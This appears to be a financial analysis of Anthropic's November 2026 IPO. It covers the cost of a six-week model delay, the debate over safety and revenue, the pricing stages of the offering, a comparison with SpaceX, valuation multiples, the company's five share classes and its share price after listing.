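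There seems to be no public estimate of the lost revenue or clear account of how investors reacted. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models and that a six-week delay pushes the whole growth path back six weeks. If sales would otherwise grow 7.6% a month, the average from July to October, they would be about 10% lower than planned once the delay took effect, a loss of about $650 million a month at October's run rate. At 4.5% growth, the loss would be about $400 million a month.

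The real cost is probably much lower, because customers can expand their use of the models already on sale and Anthropic may make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic could lose more if a rival released a better model first. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay won't reduce the compute bill much, though Anthropic can use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

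The cost of the pause in releases is even harder to estimate because the pause has no fixed end. A few weeks would do little harm, but a pause that lasted into the summer could lose Anthropic a lot of business, since its customers move to new models quickly.

Some safety researchers think the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating a slowdown with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if the safety benefit is that small, the commercial cost could still be significant, because rivals can keep training while Anthropic waits.

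### The argument over revenue and safety

On November 18, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about. The S-1 partly supports this. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

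Amodei's defense is that a successful company can change how the whole industry behaves, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top." He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the industry, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up AI development. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

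The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for that last claim, because Anthropic lost a customer by refusing terms it could have accepted. The wider argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without Anthropic, and Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own account. The argument can also justify almost any expansion, since a bigger company always has more influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

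Much depends on whether Anthropic would still hold back when doing so was expensive. In October, Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that the company would not slow down on its own. It did slow down a month later, so he was at least partly wrong. But a six-week delay was fairly cheap for a company with so much cash, and a long one would be much harder to afford from late 2027, when its compute payments rise steeply.

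In its S-1, Anthropic doesn't promise investors that safety will always come before profit. Its duties as a public benefit corporation allow directors to sacrifice profit, but don't specify how much or when. Anthropic also describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can generally choose most of its directors. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them.

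The S-1 also warns that neglecting the mission could hurt the business. Nolan reported that many employees joined because of Anthropic's focus on safety, and that some might leave if they felthe company wasn't living up to its values. Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September, about one for every $13 million of its run rate, so losing even a few dozen key researchers could delay a model by more than six weeks.

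## The stock market listing and the comparison with SpaceX

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion. That was more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. But SpaceX was valued higher, at $1.77 trillion to Anthropic's $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's valuation passed $2 trillion the next day, when trading opened at $111.50 a share.

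### From the May funding round to the public filing

The $965 billion valuation of May 28 was "post-money", meaning that it included the $65 billion investors had just put in for about 6.7% of the company. Anthropic published its $47 billion run rate in the same announcement, so outsiders could estimate revenue for the current quarter. On June 1, SiliconANGLE (2026) converted the run rate to $11.75 billion a quarter, which was within 2% of actual second-quarter revenue.

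Also on June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. A confidential submission lets SEC staff ask for changes before competitors and the public can read the document. Anthropic had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and it said the sale would depend on market conditions.

US securities law restricts how a company can promote its shares before it sells them, though the company can meet large investors privately to gauge their interest. This probably explains why Anthropic announced its run rates in February, April and May but gave July's only to investors. When it met prospective buyers in August, its latest quarterly results were for the quarter that ended in June. The $65 billion figure showed them that sales had kept rising since then.

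Investors had expected a listing in October, but it was delayed until November. A company has to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, exactly 15 days before it set a price range.

Because of the delay to November, Anthropic's prospectus had to show ordinary buyers its third-quarter results. Growth slowed sharply that quarter, and the company slipped back to an operating loss. The SEC generally treats interim accounts as out of date after about 135 days, so Anthropic could use its June accounts only until about November 12. A prospectus issued in October could therefore have ended with the strong second quarter.

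### The doubts of early November

Anthropic filed those third-quarter results on November 2, as Rijo reported. It was a bad time for AI stocks. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), a Reuters story, says investors were worried about high valuations, the cost of data centers and the sudden resignation of Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In October, the research firm New Constructs had suggested that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its eventual IPO valuation.

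On November 9, an Anthropic representative emailed banks a document offering about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then said in a second email that the pricing was wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents. The next day, Anthropic filed an amendment offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the top of that range, the offering was worth $64.4 billion, about $5 billion less than at the top of the mistaken one.

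The same amendment gave the $81 billion run rate for October 31. It was the only sales figure in the prospectus more recent than September, and it suggested that growth had picked up again after the disappointing quarter. Eight days later, after investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, the company sold more shares than planned at a price above the range. The run rate probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the meetings with investors.

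### How the offering grew to $81.3 billion

On the day it set the price, Anthropic increased the offering from the planned 825 million shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 a share, the planned shares would have raised $68.5 billion, and the extra 155 million brought in another $12.9 billion. The higher price added only $4.1 billion to what the planned shares would have raised at $78.

| Stage | Shares | Price | Total |
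|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of November 10, top of the range | 825 million | $78 | $64.4 billion |
| Planned shares at the final price | 825 million | $83 | $68.5 billion |
| IPO as priced on November 18 | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| IPO with the banks' extra shares, November 20 | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |
| IPO plus private placement, November 20 | 1,440 million | $83 | $119.5 billion |

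The banks that managed the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at the IPO price. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Most of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so some of this money will presumably go back to them as payment.

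The stages explain why headlines give such different totals. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives $107.3 billion, the IPO as priced plus the private placement. AsiaOne's $105 billion is the $81.3 billion IPO converted into Singapore dollars.

Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the shares and kept about $2 billion of the proceeds. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the IPO before costs, and $117.6 billion including the private placement (Anthropic, 2026). The combined amount nearly doubles the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September.

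It also makes the computing commitments much safer. In the stress test with flat sales, Anthropic would now end 2030 with nearly $80 billion instead of running out of money in the spring of that year. With sales halved, its money would last until about the start of 2030 instead of the autumn of 2028.

### Anthropic and SpaceX compared

SpaceX's banks also used their option to buy extra shares, so a fair comparison has to include both options or neither.

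| | Anthropic, November 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price per share | $83 | $135 |
| Raised, without the banks' option | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion |
| Raised, with the banks' option | $93.5 billion | about $86.25 billion |
| Valuation at the IPO price | about $1.5 trillion | $1.765 trillion |
| Value at the first trade | just over $2.0 trillion | about $1.96 trillion |
| Value at the first day's close | about $1.75 trillion | about $2.1 trillion |

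Anthropic raised 8.5% more than SpaceX with or without the banks' options to buy extra shares, because both options were for 15% of the original offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026) disputed the record on November 19 by comparing Anthropic's total without the option to SpaceX's total with it. The banks bought the extra Anthropic shares a day later, which removed that objection. SpaceX had announced gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but its filing lists almost exactly that amount as proceeds after costs. The $86.25 billion in the table matches both the filing and SpaceX's prospectus, as summarized in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

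SpaceX had the higher valuation at the IPO price. The last two values for SpaceX in the table are calculated from its share price, which opened 11% above the IPO price and closed 19% above it. Anthropic opened 34% up but closed at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), a gain of 17%. Constantin's article, published during the day, described Anthropic's first-day jump as bigger than SpaceX's, which was true in the morning but not by the close.

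Anthropic's valuation also depends on which shares are counted. The prospectus gave no valuation, and the estimates published with the price range ran from $916 billion to $1.45 trillion. Bot Mutiny counted 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the sale. The count rises to 15.9 billion with options and restricted stock, which mostly belong to employees and can turn into shares later. The usual $1.5 trillion figure implies about 18 billion shares at $83. The additional 2 billion or so may be shares that holders of convertible notes can claim.

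Counting only outstanding shares, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion at the IPO price and about $1.5 trillion at the opening trade, so it never reached $2 trillion that day. SpaceX's $1.765 trillion may or may not include options and similar claims. Either way, SpaceX was more valuable at the IPO price, since its figure exceeds even Anthropic's larger figure.

### What investors paid for each dollar of run rate

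Investors often compare fast-growing companies by dividing valuation by run rate. The table's August row uses the May valuation because no later share sale had set a new one. The last column shows the growth Anthropic needs to reach its 2028 revenue forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion, treating that forecast as its run rate in mid-2028.

| 2026 | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate | Yearly growth needed |
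|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, funding round | $965 billion | over $47 billion | 20.5 | 93–98% |
| August, using May's valuation | $965 billion | over $65 billion | 14.8 | 75–80% |
| November, IPO price | about $1.5 trillion | about $81 billion | 18.5 | 67–72% |

By August, growth had made the May valuation look cheap. At May's multiple of 20.5 times run-rate revenue, a run rate of $65 billion would imply a valuation of about $1.33 trillion, roughly $370 billion more than in May. Prospective buyers reportedly discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

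A multiple this high also magnifies any error in the run rate. An extra $77 million of usage in the 28-day window adds $1 billion to the run rate and, at a multiple of 20, $20 billion to the valuation. Large investors would hardly apply a multiple so mechanically, but this is why a temporary rise in sales matters more just before a share sale than at other times.

By November, investors were paying less per dollar of run rate than in May, which makes sense because Anthropic was growing more slowly. The $1.1 trillion valuation probably isn't comparable with May's, because private funding rounds usually value a company with its options included. Dividing it by the run rate gives 13.6, which makes the fall look much steeper.

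The May investors still did well. Subtracting the new money from $1.5 trillion leaves about $1.38 trillion for the shares that existed before the IPO, 43% more than the May valuation. Their gain per share was probably somewhat smaller than 43%, because Anthropic presumably issued more stock to employees between May and the IPO.

### The 2028 forecast

Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's valuation depended on the revenue forecast for 2028. The company had just lost money in a quarter and could be worth $1.5 trillion only if its sales and profits grew much larger, so buyers were paying mostly for future revenue. The IPO price was 7.5 to 7.9 times that forecast, compared with 18.5 times the current run rate.

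Suppose an investor bought at $83 and wanted a 12% annual return. By the middle of 2028, Anthropic would have to be worth about $1.8 trillion, or 9 to 9.5 times its forecast revenue. To meet the forecast, its sales have to grow about 4.5% a month. If they grew 2.8% a month instead, revenue would be about $140 billion. At the same multiple, the company would be worth about $1.3 trillion, and the investor would have lost 14% instead of gaining 20%. The loss would probably be larger, because investors tend to pay a lower multiple for slower growth.

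The required growth looks higher when measured by calendar year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it brings in about $22 billion in the fourth quarter, its revenue for the year will be about $55 billion, and it will have to grow by 86% to 91% in both 2027 and 2028. The same forecast works out to growth of 67% to 72% when measured from the October run rate, because sales had already risen well above the year's average by then.

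Even the higher rate is far below the roughly 1,200% growth in revenue in the year to the third quarter. But Anthropic would have to add about $140 billion of annual revenue in two years. In PitchBook's bear case from June, revenue takes twice as long to reach the same level, with at most $200 billion by 2030.

### Who controls the company

People who bought shares in the IPO have almost no say in how Anthropic uses their money. The company has five classes of stock, set out in Anthropic's S-1:

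| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total, from a single share | No |
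| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board, from a single share | No |

The Class F share lets the founders outvote all other shareholders combined. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and its votes increase automatically when Anthropic issues more Class A stock. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

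The founders can therefore keep control after giving away most of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Lichtenberg (2026) describes limits on their control in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which in effect leaves the decision to the other shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days.

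The founders also can't choose most of the directors, because that power belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October. Its members then were the chair, Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Unlike the founders' share, the trust's share never expires.

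So the trust has more control over the board, which appoints and dismisses executives, and the founders can't replace the trust's directors. The founders have more control over matters that go to shareholders, such as a merger, where the trust can't outvote them. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Their Class N stock gives them no vote, so their influence comes from what they sell to Anthropic and what they sell on its behalf.

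This arrangement protects decisions that reduce revenue, such as delaying a model or refusing a contract, because shareholders who dislike them can sell their shares but can't replace the board. It also protects bad decisions for the same reason, so the people who signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe the day before it listed can't expect ordinary shareholders to force a change.

Large investors have long opposed unequal voting rights, though the returns don't clearly support their position. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's data on US technology IPOs since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most sought-after companies can demand more control, so that control may not have caused the better returns.

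### The share price since the listing

Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price within about a week of the first trade, to a low of $73.85, while technology stocks in general were falling. The banks may also have been less able than usual to support the price. Banks typically sell extra shares at the start and buy them back on the market if the price drops, but Anthropic's banks had already covered theirs by using their option to buy more shares.

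The shares recovered just as quickly, rising 15.9% on November 30 to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Amodei announced the delay to the next model that day. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though some may have read the announcement only after the market closed.

Anthropic's stock closed at $121.04 on Thursday, December 3, the latest closing price available, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). That is 46% above the IPO price and values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, including options and similar claims, or 27 times October's run rate. It was already above the average target of about $116 that five optimistic analysts set when trading began. An investor who bought at $121.04 needs either faster growth than Anthropic's 2028 forecast or a much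 higher multiple than at the IPO.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21. Funds that copy the index will have to buy the stock whatever its price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates that these funds will buy about $6 billion of stock, which at $121.04 a share would equal roughly 4% of the shares sold in the IPO. Nasdaq announced the change in advance, so other investors can buy first, and the price may already reflect some of the funds' demand.

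OpenAI has not yet gone public. On June 8, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it disclosed that it had also submitted a confidential S-1, but said that it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while." Investors now expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest. At Anthropic's IPO multiple of 18.5, OpenAI's $50 billion run rate would value the company at about $925 billion. OpenAI would struggle to get that multiple on its third-quarter results, because it was growing no faster than Anthropic and losing far more money.
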